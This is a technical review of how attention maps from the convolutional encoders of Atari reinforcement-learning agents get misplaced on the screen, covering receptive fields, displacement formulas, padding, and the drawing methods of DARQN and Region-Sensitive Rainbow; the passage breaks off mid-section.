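# Spatial Information Loss in the Convolutional Encoders of Atari Agents and the Placement of Attention Maps

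## How an Atari agent sees the screen and how its attention is drawn

An Atari agent is a program that learns by trial and error to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action and receives the change in score. Over millions of frames, it adjusts itself to score higher. This is called reinforcement learning. The agent chooses its actions with a neural network, which for Atari usually has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the agent chose a particular action.

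Some researchers build an attention layer into the network. The layer assigns a weight to each position on a small grid, often 7 by 7. They then stretch the grid over the game image and colour it by weight. A bright patch on the ball suggests that the agent is using the ball. However, because the image passes through several convolutional layers before it reaches the grid, grid positions correspond only loosely to places on the screen, and a bright patch can appear beside the object that caused it.

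### From the screen to a grid of features

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern for how an agent receives the game. The console produces 60 frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in up to 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area, because their convolution code accepted only square inputs. The version that became standard in 2015 skips the crop and scales the whole screen to 84 by 84, so each grey pixel covers 2.5 rows of the original but only 1.9 columns. It also takes the larger value of each pixel across two successive frames, because the console can show only a few moving objects at once and some games draw an object only on every other frame.

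This preprocessing has hardly changed since. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which studies games with rare rewards, still uses the standard version, which takes the maximum over the last two of every four frames, resizes the result to 84 by 84, and stacks the four latest images into one input.

That last step, the frame stack, is there because a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes stacking as a way to supply what one observation lacks that takes little computation. Since the agent acts only on every fourth frame, four stacked pictures reach back twelve frames, or a fifth of a second. Anything that moves in that time appears in several places in one input, which leaves a distinct trace in attention maps.

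The stack then enters the encoder, the convolutional layers that turn pixels into a grid of features. A convolution slides a small array of weights, called the filter, across its input. At each stop it multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The stride is the distance between stops, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, stride s and padding p on each side, the output width is (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, rounded down (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

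For example, suppose one pixel in a row of seven has brightness 6 and the rest have 0. A filter with weights 1, 2, 1 slides along the row with stride 2 and no padding. The formula gives three cells, which cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Pooling then slides a window along these cells. The window has no learned weights and just takes the maximum, average or sum of the values inside it. Here it is two cells wide, moves one cell at a time and keeps the maximum.

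| Lit pixel | The three cells after the convolution | The two cells after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 6, 6, 0 | 6, 6 |
| 4th | 0, 12, 0 | 12, 12 |
| 5th | 0, 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

The third pixel appears in two cells because the filter is wider than its stride, so neighbouring windows share a pixel, which is called an overlapping convolution. Padding the row with one zero at each end shifts every window by one pixel and yields four cells, centred on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7. The same lit third pixel now gives 0, 12, 0, 0.

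The receptive field of a cell is the region of the input that can influence it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a rule for calculating its width. The calculation starts at the last layer with a width of 1 and works backwards, multiplying the width by the stride s and adding k − s at each layer, where k is the kernel width. In the example, the pooling layer increases the width from 1 to 2, and the convolution increases it to 2 × 2 + (3 − 2) = 5. Each of the two final cells therefore depends on five of the seven pixels, the first on pixels 1 to 5 and the second on pixels 3 to 7.

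Real layers run many filters side by side, and each filter produces its own grid, so each cell holds one number per filter. These numbers are the cell's channels. The standard encoder of 2015 has three layers, with filters 8 pixels, 4 cells and 3 cells wide, strides of 4, 2 and 1, and no padding. By the formula above, the width goes from 84 to 20, then 9, then 7. The output is a feature grid of 7 by 7 cells with 64 channels each. An ordinary agent without attention passes all 3,136 numbers to a layer of 512 units, each connected to every number, and a last layer turns their outputs into one score for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows.

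### Attention inside the agent, saliency afterwards

An attention layer goes between the feature grid and the layers that choose the action. The form that matters most here is soft attention, and Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, write it in three steps. A small network f takes the channels z of cell i and returns a score, e_i = f(z_i). A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

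α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

Finally, the layer multiplies the channels of each cell by the cell's weight, giving α_i z_i, and passes the result on. The weights, one per cell, are the attention map. The rewards that train the rest of the network also train f, so the agent learns where to look without being told.

In the row with its third pixel lit, the cells hold 6, 6 and 0 before any pooling. The same f scores every cell, so the first two get equal scores whatever f is. If the scores are 2, 2 and 0, the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the attention map shows two equally bright spots for one lit pixel.

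Saliency maps show how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Unlike attention weights, they are usually calculated after training, on an agent that was not designed to be explained. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separates intrinsic explanations, where the agent's policy is readable by design, from post-hoc explanations made after learning. Attention does not fit fully into either category. Its weights scale the features and are therefore part of the agent's computation, but the layers after them are as opaque as in any other network. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) calls it built-in saliency.

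Gradient saliency takes the derivative of an output, such as the score of the action "left", with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a tiny change in that pixel would move the score a lot. The derivative is quick to calculate and has an exact meaning, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the resulting saliency maps poor. They attributed this to the fact that a derivative measures a kind of change that need not resemble anything that could happen on a screen.

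Their own method was perturbation saliency. They blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the agent again and measured how far its action scores moved:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original input, I′ is the input with a blur centred on pixel (i, j), and π is the action scores before the last softmax. If the blur covers the ball in Pong, the agent becomes less certain where the ball is, and a large S means this uncertainty mattered. To save time, they calculated S only at every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarged the map to the size of the screen and added it to one of the colour channels.

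Perturbation maps are enlarged too, but each saliency score has a known position on the screen from the start. The score for a blur around pixel (40, 25) applies to that pixel, give or take the width of the blur. An attention weight belongs to a cell, so whoever draws the map has to decide where on the screen to put it.

### Putting the grid back on the screen

Researchers usually stretch the grid to the size of the frame. Pham and Cangelosi call simple upsampling common practice, and Nikulin and colleagues list plain upscaling for several earlier attention agents (with asterisks, because some of the papers are vague about their method). When a 7 by 7 map is stretched to 84 by 84, each cell covers a block of 12 by 12 grey pixels, or 30 rows by about 23 columns of the original screen. Interpolation between neighbouring cells then smooths the blocks into blobs.

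Stretching the attention map over the screen assumes that each cell represents the patch of screen beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the same assumption in class activation mapping, a related way of drawing heat maps for image classifiers that treats each position on the small map as the feature for the input pixels at the same place. But a cell's receptive field can be much larger than that patch, and in the worst case the heat map doesn't highlight the pixel that decided the outcome.

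The seven-pixel row gives an example. When its two pooled cells are stretched over the row, each covers three and a half pixels. The first cell's block therefore ends in the middle of pixel 4, although the cell depends on pixels 1 to 5. If pixels 5 and 6 are both lit, the pooled cells hold 6 and 18. If f gives 6 a much higher score than 18, nearly all the weight falls on the first cell and the map highlights the left side of the row. But the 6 comes entirely from pixel 5, which the map leaves dark.

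Three distortions follow, and they have different remedies. One is displacement, the distance between where a weight appears and where the pixels behind it lie. The first pooled cell's receptive field is centred on pixel 3, but the centre of its block is three quarters of a pixel further left. The second cell's block is off by the same amount to the right. The standard encoder also shifts weights outward, by nothing at the middle cell and by 12 grey pixels, the width of a whole block, at the edges of the picture.

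Blur is the spreading of a weight over an area larger than the object that caused it. Some blur is unavoidable when a block covers 30 rows of screen and the object is a ball, but the size of the receptive field overstates it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that influence within the field follows a bell curve, strong in the middle and faint at the edges, so the area that matters is smaller than the full field. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) spreads each cell's value over the screen in the shape of that bell curve instead of interpolating between neighbouring cells. The resulting map represents the blur more accurately but is no sharper.

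Splitting occurs when one object appears in several cells, as with the third pixel above. Pham and Cangelosi call it the one-to-many problem. They attribute both splitting and displacement to overlapping convolutions, and say the two cause attention maps that nobody can make sense of. The geometry is hard to dispute, but whether it explains these maps is an empirical question. A map can also make no sense because the agent never learned anything sensible.

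The same problem occurs in some image classifiers that explain their answers by highlighting a part of the image that resembles a part seen in training. They too use interpolation to place a small similarity map on the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes showing the network each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalising it if the similarity map changes. The same reasoning applies to Atari agents, because if the highlighted pixels are the ones that matter, hiding the others should make little difference.

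### Lost, or only moved

"Loss of spatial information" can mean two things, and only one of them hurts the agent.

In the table above, a lit third pixel and a lit fifth pixel both end as 6, 6. Pooling removes the difference between them, and no later layer can recover it.

Without the pooling, the encoder could use two filters, one with weights 1, 0, 0 and the other with weights 0, 0, 1. The first cell then holds the channel values 6 and 0 if the first pixel is lit, or 0 and 6 if the third is lit. The channels therefore preserve the pixel's position, and the layers that choose the action can use it. The attention map can't show this position because the cell gets one weight and one block on the screen whichever pixel was lit.

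Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether a network can still report position after each channel is averaged over the whole grid into a single number. They placed a small photograph in one square of an otherwise black board and trained a network to name the square. It was right every time on boards of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. When they shuffled the order of the channels after the averaging, accuracy on the 7 by 7 board fell to between 21 and 24 percent, depending on the padding, compared with 2 percent for guessing. The network had therefore encoded position in the channels and their order. Because these networks were trained to report location, the result shows that channels can hold position, but it doesn't establish that a game-playing agent's channels do. However, further tests by the same group also recovered positions from networks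 trained for ordinary image tasks.

Atari agents' play offers indirect evidence that an encoder's channels can hold finer positions than its grid. The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that needed the paddle at a particular spot. Its encoder has four layers with stride 2, which reduce an 80 by 80 picture to a grid of 5 by 5 cells, 16 pixels apart. It is hard to see how the agent could place the paddle that well from the grid positions alone. A map of an agent's attention can therefore misplace objects even when the encoder holds their positions quite precisely.

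### What people conclude from the maps

The misplacement matters because people use the maps as evidence, not only as illustrations. Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know whether agents earn their points for the right or the wrong reasons. In Pong, their saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly highlighted the approaching ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised the behaviour of one predictable opponent and would not be robust against another. That inference depends on which of two small objects was bright. They computed their scores by blurring known pixels, so the location is fairly reliable. The same picture drawn from an attention grid with cells 16 pixels apart would be much weaker evidence, because a spot on the paddle could belong to a ball close by.

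People typically look at attention maps for a few frames from one trained agent and then describe its strategy. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) consider this habit prone to storytelling after the fact. An attention spot halfway between two objects encourages such storytelling.

For a trained network, there is no known correct explanation to check a saliency map against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that such a map can be "plausible, confident, and wrong" with no way to tell. They rebuilt the console as a differentiable program that reproduces 64 games pixel for pixel, so that researchers can compare an explanation with a mechanism they know completely. So far they have demonstrated this on the path from joystick to screen, which does not explain why a trained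 agent acts as it does. The location of a cell's receptive field is much easier to determine, because it depends on filter widths, strides and padding rather than on what the agent has learned.

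## The standard encoder: where each cell of the 7 by 7 grid looks

The Deep Q-Network of 2015 learned 49 Atari games with one network design, and its encoder became the standard. The encoder's three convolutional layers have 32, 64 and 64 filters, and a rectifier after each layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of filters and the rectifiers do not change which pixels can affect a given cell, so those pixels are the same in every game.

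### Forty-nine overlapping windows

With filters 8, 4 and 3 wide, strides of 4, 2 and 1, and no padding, the layers reduce a width of 84 pixels to 20, 9 and then 7 cells. The divisions in the output-width formula leave no remainder, so the last filter position in each layer ends exactly at the edge and the filters cover every pixel.

The backward rule for receptive fields, with r_l for the width in cells of layer l, k_l for the filter width and s_l for the stride, is

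r_(l−1) = s_l · r_l + (k_l − s_l)

Along each axis, one cell of the final grid depends on 1 × 1 + (3 − 1) = 3 cells of the 9 by 9 grid. Those three depend on 2 × 3 + (4 − 2) = 8 cells of the 20 by 20 grid, and those eight depend on 4 × 8 + (8 − 4) = 36 pixels.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* also solves this recursion in closed form. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it:

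r_0 = 1 + 7 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 36

The last layer adds 16 of the 36 pixels of width, more than either of the other layers, even though it has the smallest filter and moves only one cell at a time. This is because neighboring cells in its input are 8 pixels apart on the screen.

The distance between the windows of neighbouring cells is the cumulative stride, the product of the strides so far, given by S_l = s_l · S_(l−1) with S_0 = 1. It is 4 after the first layer and 8 after the second and third, so neighbouring windows in the final grid start 8 pixels apart. Each window is 36 pixels wide, so horizontal neighbours share 28 of those 36 columns. Two cells in the same row share no pixels only if they are at least five cells apart, and a row has only seven cells.

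A cell depends on a square of 36 by 36 pixels, or 18 percent of the frame, but the stretched attention map shows it as a block of 12 by 12 pixels, or 2 percent.

### Displacement pushes every spot outwards

Positions are measured in pixels from the left edge of the frame, so the first pixel runs from 0 to 1 and the frame ends at 84. Cells in a row are numbered from 0 to 6. The window of cell m runs from 8m to 8m + 36, so its true centre is at 8m + 18. The cell's block on the stretched map runs from 12m to 12m + 12, so its drawn centre is at 12m + 6. The true centre minus the drawn centre is 12 − 4m.

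| Cell | Window | Centre of window | Centre of drawn block | True minus drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 36 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 to 44 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 to 52 | 34 | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | 24 to 60 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 to 68 | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| 5 | 40 to 76 | 58 | 66 | −8 |
| 6 | 48 to 84 | 66 | 78 | −12 |

The same numbers apply to the rows. On the original screen, 12 pixels in the greyscale image correspond to about 23 pixels horizontally or 30 vertically, and a corner cell is off by both amounts.

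As the table shows, stretching the map spreads the centres outward from the middle of the screen by a factor of 1.5, because the window centres are 8 pixels apart and the block centres are 12 pixels apart. The true centres all lie in the central 48 by 48 pixels, about a third of the frame's area, but the stretched map spreads them over 72 by 72 pixels.

Each block at least lies inside its own window. A bright block in the top left corner covers part of the area its cell depends on, but only the outermost ninth.

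Most of the displacement arises in the last layer. If an agent computed attention right after the first layer, the stretched map would misplace the centres by at most 1.9 pixels. After the second layer the maximum is 5.3, and after the third it is 12.

Researchers noticed the mismatch well before anyone wrote a formula for it in Atari agents. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* that overlaying a 7 by 7 map wrongly treats each cell's receptive field as one square of a 7 by 7 grid, and they called the resulting localization "highly inaccurate". Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) examined the same fault in class activation maps for image classifiers in *On the receptive field misalignment in CAM-based visual explanations*. Pham and Cangelosi believed they were the first to address it in attention models. Yang and colleagues arguably did so earlier, but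 the general formula is Pham and Cangelosi's.

### The displacement formula

Pham and Cangelosi consider a single convolution with filter width L and stride S on an input of width W. For cell m they give the horizontal displacement as

D = mS(1 − 1/q) + l(1 − S/(Lq)), with q = 1 + (S − L)/W

The vertical formula is the same but uses the row number and the height of the input. Their paper doesn't define l, but the formula works if l is a pixel's distance from the left edge of the cell's window, between 0 and L. D is then the pixel's true position minus its position in the stretched map.

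The derivation takes four steps:

1. Without padding, the number of cells is (W − L)/S + 1, which equals Wq/S.
2. Stretching the cells over the full width W gives each of them a block of width S/q.
3. A pixel at distance l inside window m has the true position mS + l.
4. The map squeezes a window of width L into a block of width S/q. The same pixel therefore corresponds to the point mS/q + l · S/(Lq) on the map.

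Subtracting the last position from the true one gives the formula. The quantity 1/q is the magnification described above.

The formula also works for a whole stack of layers if L is the receptive field and S the cumulative stride, because an unpadded stack in which every division comes out even has (W − L)/S + 1 cells too. With L = 36, S = 8 and W = 84, q is 1 − 28/84 = 2/3. The block width is 8 ÷ 2/3 = 12, and the formula becomes

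D = −4m + (2/3)l

At the centre of the window l is 18, which gives 12 − 4m, the same result as the table.

The second term matters when the evidence lies away from the centre of the window. In cell 0, a pixel at the right rim has l = 36 and D = 24. In cell 6, a pixel at the left rim has D = −24. Twenty-four grey pixels correspond to 46 columns or 60 rows on the original screen. This slightly understates the offset a viewer sees, because D is the distance from the rim of the window to the rim of the bright block, and the middle of the block is 30 grey pixels from the pixel.

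The two terms also behave differently over time. The displacement of a cell's centre is the same in every frame and for every agent with this encoder. If a spot sits to the left of an object in one frame and to the right in the next, the change must come from something else, such as where the evidence lies within the window or which cell gets the weight.

When the filter width equals the stride, q and S/L are both 1, so both brackets are zero. The windows lie side by side without overlapping, and each block covers exactly the pixels its cell depends on. In a stack, the filter width must equal the stride in every layer. Pham and Cangelosi use this case in their agent, computing attention before any windows overlap.

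The formula holds only if the windows fill the frame. Filters 8 pixels wide with stride 8 fit ten times into 84 pixels, with 4 pixels left over. Stretching the ten cells over the full width therefore still puts the last centre 3.8 pixels too far out. Choosing a filter width that divides 84 avoids this minor error.

### Padding can remove most of the displacement

Pham and Cangelosi's claim that displacement is unavoidable with ordinary convolutional encoders is too strong for the displacement of centres, as a variant of the standard encoder shows. RLHive's *Source code for hive.agents.qnets.atari.nature_atari_dqn* describes its network as the one from the original 2015 paper, with the same filters and strides, but adds one cell of padding on each side in the second and third layers. The grid's width then goes from 20 to 10 to 10 cells instead of 20 to 9 to 7.

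The windows are still 36 pixels wide and still start 8 pixels apart, but the padding moves the first one 12 pixels to the left, so a third of it lies outside the screen. Counting from m = 0, the window centres are now at 8m + 6. A 10-cell map stretched over 84 pixels has its block centres at 8.4m + 4.2. The difference is 1.8 − 0.4m, which is at most 1.8 pixels in either direction.

So two agents that both use "the 2015 network" can differ in displacement by a factor of more than six. Anyone reading an attention map has to check the code for the padding, since the name of the architecture doesn't specify it. The padding doesn't reduce the overlap between windows, however.

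### One ball in fifteen cells

A pixel at position x lies in the window of every cell m for which 8m ≤ x < 8m + 36. In the unpadded encoder, the 8 pixels nearest the left edge of the frame lie only in the window of cell 0. The count rises by one every 8 pixels inwards until it reaches 4. In the middle 36 pixels of the frame it alternates between 4 and 5, because the 36-pixel window is 4.5 times as wide as the 8-pixel spacing between cells.

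The counts for columns and rows multiply, so a pixel near the middle of the screen can influence 16, 20 or 25 of the 49 cells, while a pixel in the corner can influence only one. The average over the whole frame is 9. The cells that a pixel can influence are its projective field, which *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) defines as the set of units that a unit feeds.

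Suppose a ball covers two by two grey pixels, about 4 by 5 pixels on the original screen, and its centre is 21 grey pixels from the left and 42 from the top. The ball lies in the windows of fifteen cells, those in columns 0 to 2 and rows 1 to 5. On the stretched map, the blocks for these cells together cover 36 by 60 grey pixels, or 31 percent of the screen, but only the block in column 1 and row 3 covers the ball.

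Training determines which of the fifteen cells lights up. The ball sits at a different place in each window, so each cell has different channel values, and the small network f that scores the cells can prefer any of them. It might learn to favour cells with the ball low in the window and slightly right of centre. The cell in column 0 and row 1 is one of these, with the ball 21 pixels from the left edge of its window and 34 from the top. If this cell gets most of the weight, the map shows a spot centred 6 pixels from the left and 18 from the top. On the original screen, the spot is about 29 columns to the left of the ball and 60 rows above it, more than a quarter of the screen's height. A viewer would probably conclude that the agent was watching something other than the ball.

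If the ball moves 8 grey pixels to the right across an empty background, each window's pattern moves exactly one cell to the right, and so does the weight. One cell is 12 pixels wide on the map, so the spot moves 1.5 times as far as the ball. If the ball moves less than 8 pixels, its position within each window changes, and the spot can either stay where it is or jump. The spot can therefore lag behind the ball and then overtake it even when the agent tracks the ball well.

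The count of 15 is an upper limit on the splitting. The fifteen cells form a solid 3 by 5 rectangle, so equal weights would produce one blob. Separate bright spots appear only if f gives some cells high scores and the cells between them low scores. The overlap makes that possible, but we can't tell from the arithmetic how often it happens.

### Pixels near the middle of a window count for more

So far this section has counted every pixel in the 36 by 36 window equally, which overstates the blur. A pixel influences a cell through paths that each use one filter weight per layer, and pixels near the middle of the window have more of these paths than pixels at the rim.

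In the standard encoder, the width of the window divides into nine groups of four pixels. From left to right across the groups, the number of paths from each pixel to the cell is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. In two dimensions, a pixel's horizontal and vertical counts are multiplied, so a pixel in the centre of the window has 16 paths and a pixel in its corner has one.

Luo and colleagues connect such counts to influence, which they measure as the derivative of the cell's value with respect to the pixel. If all filter weights equal one and there are no rectifiers, the derivative is simply the number of paths. If the weights are random with an average of zero, as they are at the start of training, the derivative averages zero too, but its variance is proportional to the number of paths. Rectifiers only add a constant factor, provided one accepts some simplifying assumptions about their inputs.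 Luo and colleagues call the region with noticeable influence the effective receptive field. (The 2017 paper on projective fields uses the same term for the entire 36-pixel window, which is a trap for anyone comparing the two.)

Path counts make the displacement at the edges look worse, because a corner cell's block covers the corner of its window, where the pixels matter least. Only 6 percent of the cell's paths begin there, compared with 25 percent for the middle cell, whose block covers the centre of its window.

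The bell curve that Luo and colleagues derived is a limit for many layers. This encoder has only three, and its path counts form a hill with a flat top. Their standard deviation is 8.2 pixels along each axis, compared with 10.4 if influence were even across the window, so the concentration is fairly mild. It is much stronger in deeper networks, because the window grows in proportion to the number of layers while the effective field grows only with its square root. In a network of 16 residual blocks for labelling street scenes, Luo and colleagues measured an effective field only about 100 pixels across before training, in a window 505 pixels wide. The path counts don't support a similar dependence on a small spot in the middle of the window for an Atari cell.

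Training also changes the effective field. It grew to about 150 pixels in the street-scene network and also grew markedly in a classifier of small photographs, so path counts describe the field only at the start of training. Both networks are far deeper than the Atari encoder and have skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, so we can't infer from them how an agent's windows look after 50 million frames of Pong.

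The effective field also depends on the image content. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) measured it in a network that imitates image filters such as smoothing. For a point on a flat area, the field grew as the smoothing setting increased, but stayed mostly within the object's boundary. For a point on a strong edge, the field was small at every setting. If something similar happens in Atari encoders, the same cell could have a wide field over empty background and a narrow one over a wall of bricks.

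The profile can also have more than one peak. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of DeepLab, an image-labelling network whose filters have gaps between their weights. Its receptive fields resemble a checkerboard, and so do its activation maps, even when the object is in one place. The standard Atari encoder's filters have no such gaps. Each filter's width is a multiple of its stride, and the path counts rise and fall smoothly.

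A cell's channels and its score e_i depend only on its window, but its attention weight α_i depends on all 49 cells, because the softmax divides by a sum over all of them. A cell's weight can rise because an enemy at the other end of the screen disappeared and the score of a distant cell dropped. A spot on the attention map can therefore brighten even when nothing in its window has changed.

### What better drawing can repair

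Moving each weight from 12m + 6 to 8m + 18 removes the displacement of centres and takes a few lines of code, with no retraining. How much this helps depends on how large the displacement is relative to the remaining error.

Suppose the pixel that mattered is equally likely to lie at the start of any of the cell's paths. On the stretched map, the centre of the cell's block is then 9.4 pixels away from that pixel along each axis, averaged over all seven positions. Placing the centres correctly reduces this average to 6.8 pixels. For the outermost cells, the average falls from 12.4 to 6.8. Correct placement therefore removes about a quarter of the error overall and almost half at the edges. The remaining error comes from the size of the window, and no choice of centre can reduce it further.

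In some cases the correction can move the spot further from the ball. If the agent in the example puts its weight on the cell in column 2 and row 3, the stretched map shows a spot 9 pixels to the right of the ball. The corrected map moves the spot to the true centre of the window, 13 pixels to the right of the ball. The stretched map was closer only because its outward shift happened to be towards the ball.

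Ordinary bilinear interpolation calculates each screen pixel of the attention map from the four nearest cells, although as many as 25 cells depend on that pixel. Because of this overlap, the method in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* is more suitable. It spreads each cell's value over the screen as a bell curve, so every cell contributes to every pixel. In the standard encoder, with the curves at the true centres and a standard deviation of 8.2 grey pixels, a single bright cell would appear as a blob 19 grey pixels wide at half its peak brightness, or about 37 columns by 48 rows of the original screen.

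*FeatUp* (2024) sharpens class activation maps by training an upsampler that turns coarse features into fine ones, from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 in its test, and computing the map from the fine features. On 2,000 photographs, the resulting maps better identified regions that affect the classification. An Atari agent, however, chooses its action using 49 weights, one for each cell. Applying f to finer features would produce thousands of weights that the agent never used, so the sharper map would be a reconstruction and would need its own test.

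Another option is to trace a cell's score back to the pixels by taking derivatives, as Yang and colleagues do. The derivative is zero everywhere outside the cell's window, so the result can't highlight the wrong part of the screen, and inside the window it can separate a ball from the background. But this method has the weakness that Greydanus and colleagues found in gradient saliency.

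## DARQN and Region-Sensitive Rainbow: two ways to put a 7 by 7 map on the screen

Two early attention agents used the standard encoder's 7 by 7 grid, and neither simply stretched its map over the screen. A hackathon team built the Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network (DARQN) in 2015, and Region-Sensitive Rainbow followed at the end of 2018. Stronger agents overtook both long ago, but the two agents' maps are still worth studying because both drawing methods put a cell's weight where its window is. Any remaining errors in the pictures therefore can't come from displaced centres.

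### DARQN adds up the whole grid

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) builds on DRQN, an earlier agent by Hausknecht and Stone. DRQN replaces the large fully connected layer of the Deep Q-Network (DQN) with an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. It sees only the latest frame, so it has to infer motion from memory instead of from a stack of frames. DARQN also takes a single 84 by 84 greyscale frame. Its encoder is the standard one with 256 filters in the last layer instead of 64, so the output is 49 vectors of 256 numbers, one for each cell of the 7 by 7 map.

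A small attention network scores each vector v_i together with h, the LSTM's output from the previous step:

e_i = w · tanh(A v_i + W h + b) + c

A softmax turns the scores into weights g_i, and the network adds up the weighted vectors:

z = Σ_i g_i v_i

The agent learns A, W, w, b and c. The weights g_i are the attention map, and the LSTM receives only the weighted sum z from the screen.

Since h is the same for every cell, the memory can change which patterns score well, but two cells with identical channels still get identical weights, regardless of their positions.

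The sum makes the network much smaller. DQN needs 1.6 million connections between its 3,136 feature values and the next layer, whereas DARQN passes on only 256 values. For Seaquest, DARQN has 845,171 parameters and DQN has 1,693,362. However, z is the same whether a vector came from the left or the right of the grid, so position is lost unless the channels encode it.

That is the soft variant. In the hard variant, the agent treats the 49 weights as probabilities, uses them to pick one cell at random, and passes on only that cell's vector. A random pick isn't differentiable, so Sorokin and colleagues trained the attention network with REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely if it led to a better return than a second network predicted. The paper's update rule reverses this comparison, presumably because of a misprint. To steady the training, they started from the soft agent's trained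 encoder and used the soft sum about half the time.

Each score below is the best of 100 evaluations over 5 million training steps.

| Game | DQN | DRQN | DARQN, soft | DARQN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 7,263 | 3,005 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 5,356 | 2,510 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 197 | 128 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 650 | 558 |
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 11 | 20 |

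Soft attention did far better than DQN on Seaquest and Gopher, and far worse on Breakout. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that the Breakout scores were low because they had trained the LSTM over only four steps at a time, so they repeated the experiment with ten. The scores rose a little, but neither variant matched DQN's score.

The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because the DRQN also trained with four steps and scored 72. The score dropped further, to 11, with the attention layer, although the DRQN also updated its weights four times as often. Nikulin and colleagues later suspected that summing over the grid loses the position of the ball and paddle.

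On Seaquest, the hard-attention agent never learned that the submarine has to surface regularly. Sorokin and colleagues blamed this on REINFORCE's tendency to get stuck in a local optimum.

### Sending the weights back through the encoder's shape

To draw a map, Sorokin and colleagues filled 256 grids of 7 by 7 with the attention weights and enlarged them through layers with the same structure as the encoder, run in reverse. These layers increase the width from 7 to 9, then 20, then 84. Each weight spreads only to the pixels that its cell depends on, so the spot for cell m is centred on the cell's window, at 8m + 18. Stretching the map would centre it at 12m + 6 instead. Nikulin and colleagues list the method as "upscale" in their table of earlier agents, which does not distinguish it from stretching.

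Sorokin and colleagues don't report the filter weights of the drawing layers. If the weights were all equal, each spot would be the flat-topped hill of path counts from the previous section, and it couldn't peak in the outermost 12 pixels of the frame.

The reversed layers also brighten the middle of the screen, where more windows overlap. If an agent spreads its attention evenly over all 49 cells, a stretched map tints the whole screen evenly, but the reversed layers make the middle 144 times as bright as the corners. This is because a pixel in the middle has 12 × 12 paths to the grid and a corner pixel has one. The agent would seem to be watching the centre of the screen when it has no preference. Dividing each pixel's brightness by its number of paths would fix this.

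The published pictures show a few frames that the researchers picked, and the attention in them looks sensible. In Breakout, the soft agent's spot follows the ball. In Seaquest, it rests mostly on the oxygen gauge while the submarine is under water and moves to the submarine as it rises. The Breakout agent averages 11 points, however, so even if its map follows the ball, the agent soon misses it.

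Pham and Cangelosi consider DARQN's maps vague and poorly focused on the important objects. If they are right, blur is a good candidate for the cause. Even if one cell had all the weight, its hill would cover 36 by 36 grey pixels, or about 69 columns by 90 rows of the original screen. Splitting could add to the problem, and so could an agent that hasn't learned the game. Displaced centres are not a cause, since the drawing method avoids them.

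In *Learning to Predict Where to Look in Interactive Environments*, Mousavi, Schukat and colleagues (2016) compared the attention maps of a close relative of DARQN with human judgments. They used the standard encoder with 64 channels and described the frame as divided into 49 regions, one per vector, an assumption that the overlapping windows violate. Three people learned five games, watched recordings of the agent and clicked where they thought a player should look. The researchers then rescaled each attention map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and took its value at each click.

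The mean agreement was 0.74, so the maps matched people's choices better than chance. Agreement ranged from 1.33 in Breakout to 0.19 in Phoenix, where a generic model of eye-catching image regions scored higher, at 0.27. Low values are hard to interpret, however, because a map that shows a well-chosen weight 12 pixels too far out scores lower at the clicked point, just as it would if the agent had ignored the object.

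### Region-Sensitive Rainbow keeps all 49 cells

Yang and colleagues added attention to Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several later improvements. The agent gets the usual stack of four frames. Its encoder has the standard filters and strides, but the first layer has one pixel of padding on each side.

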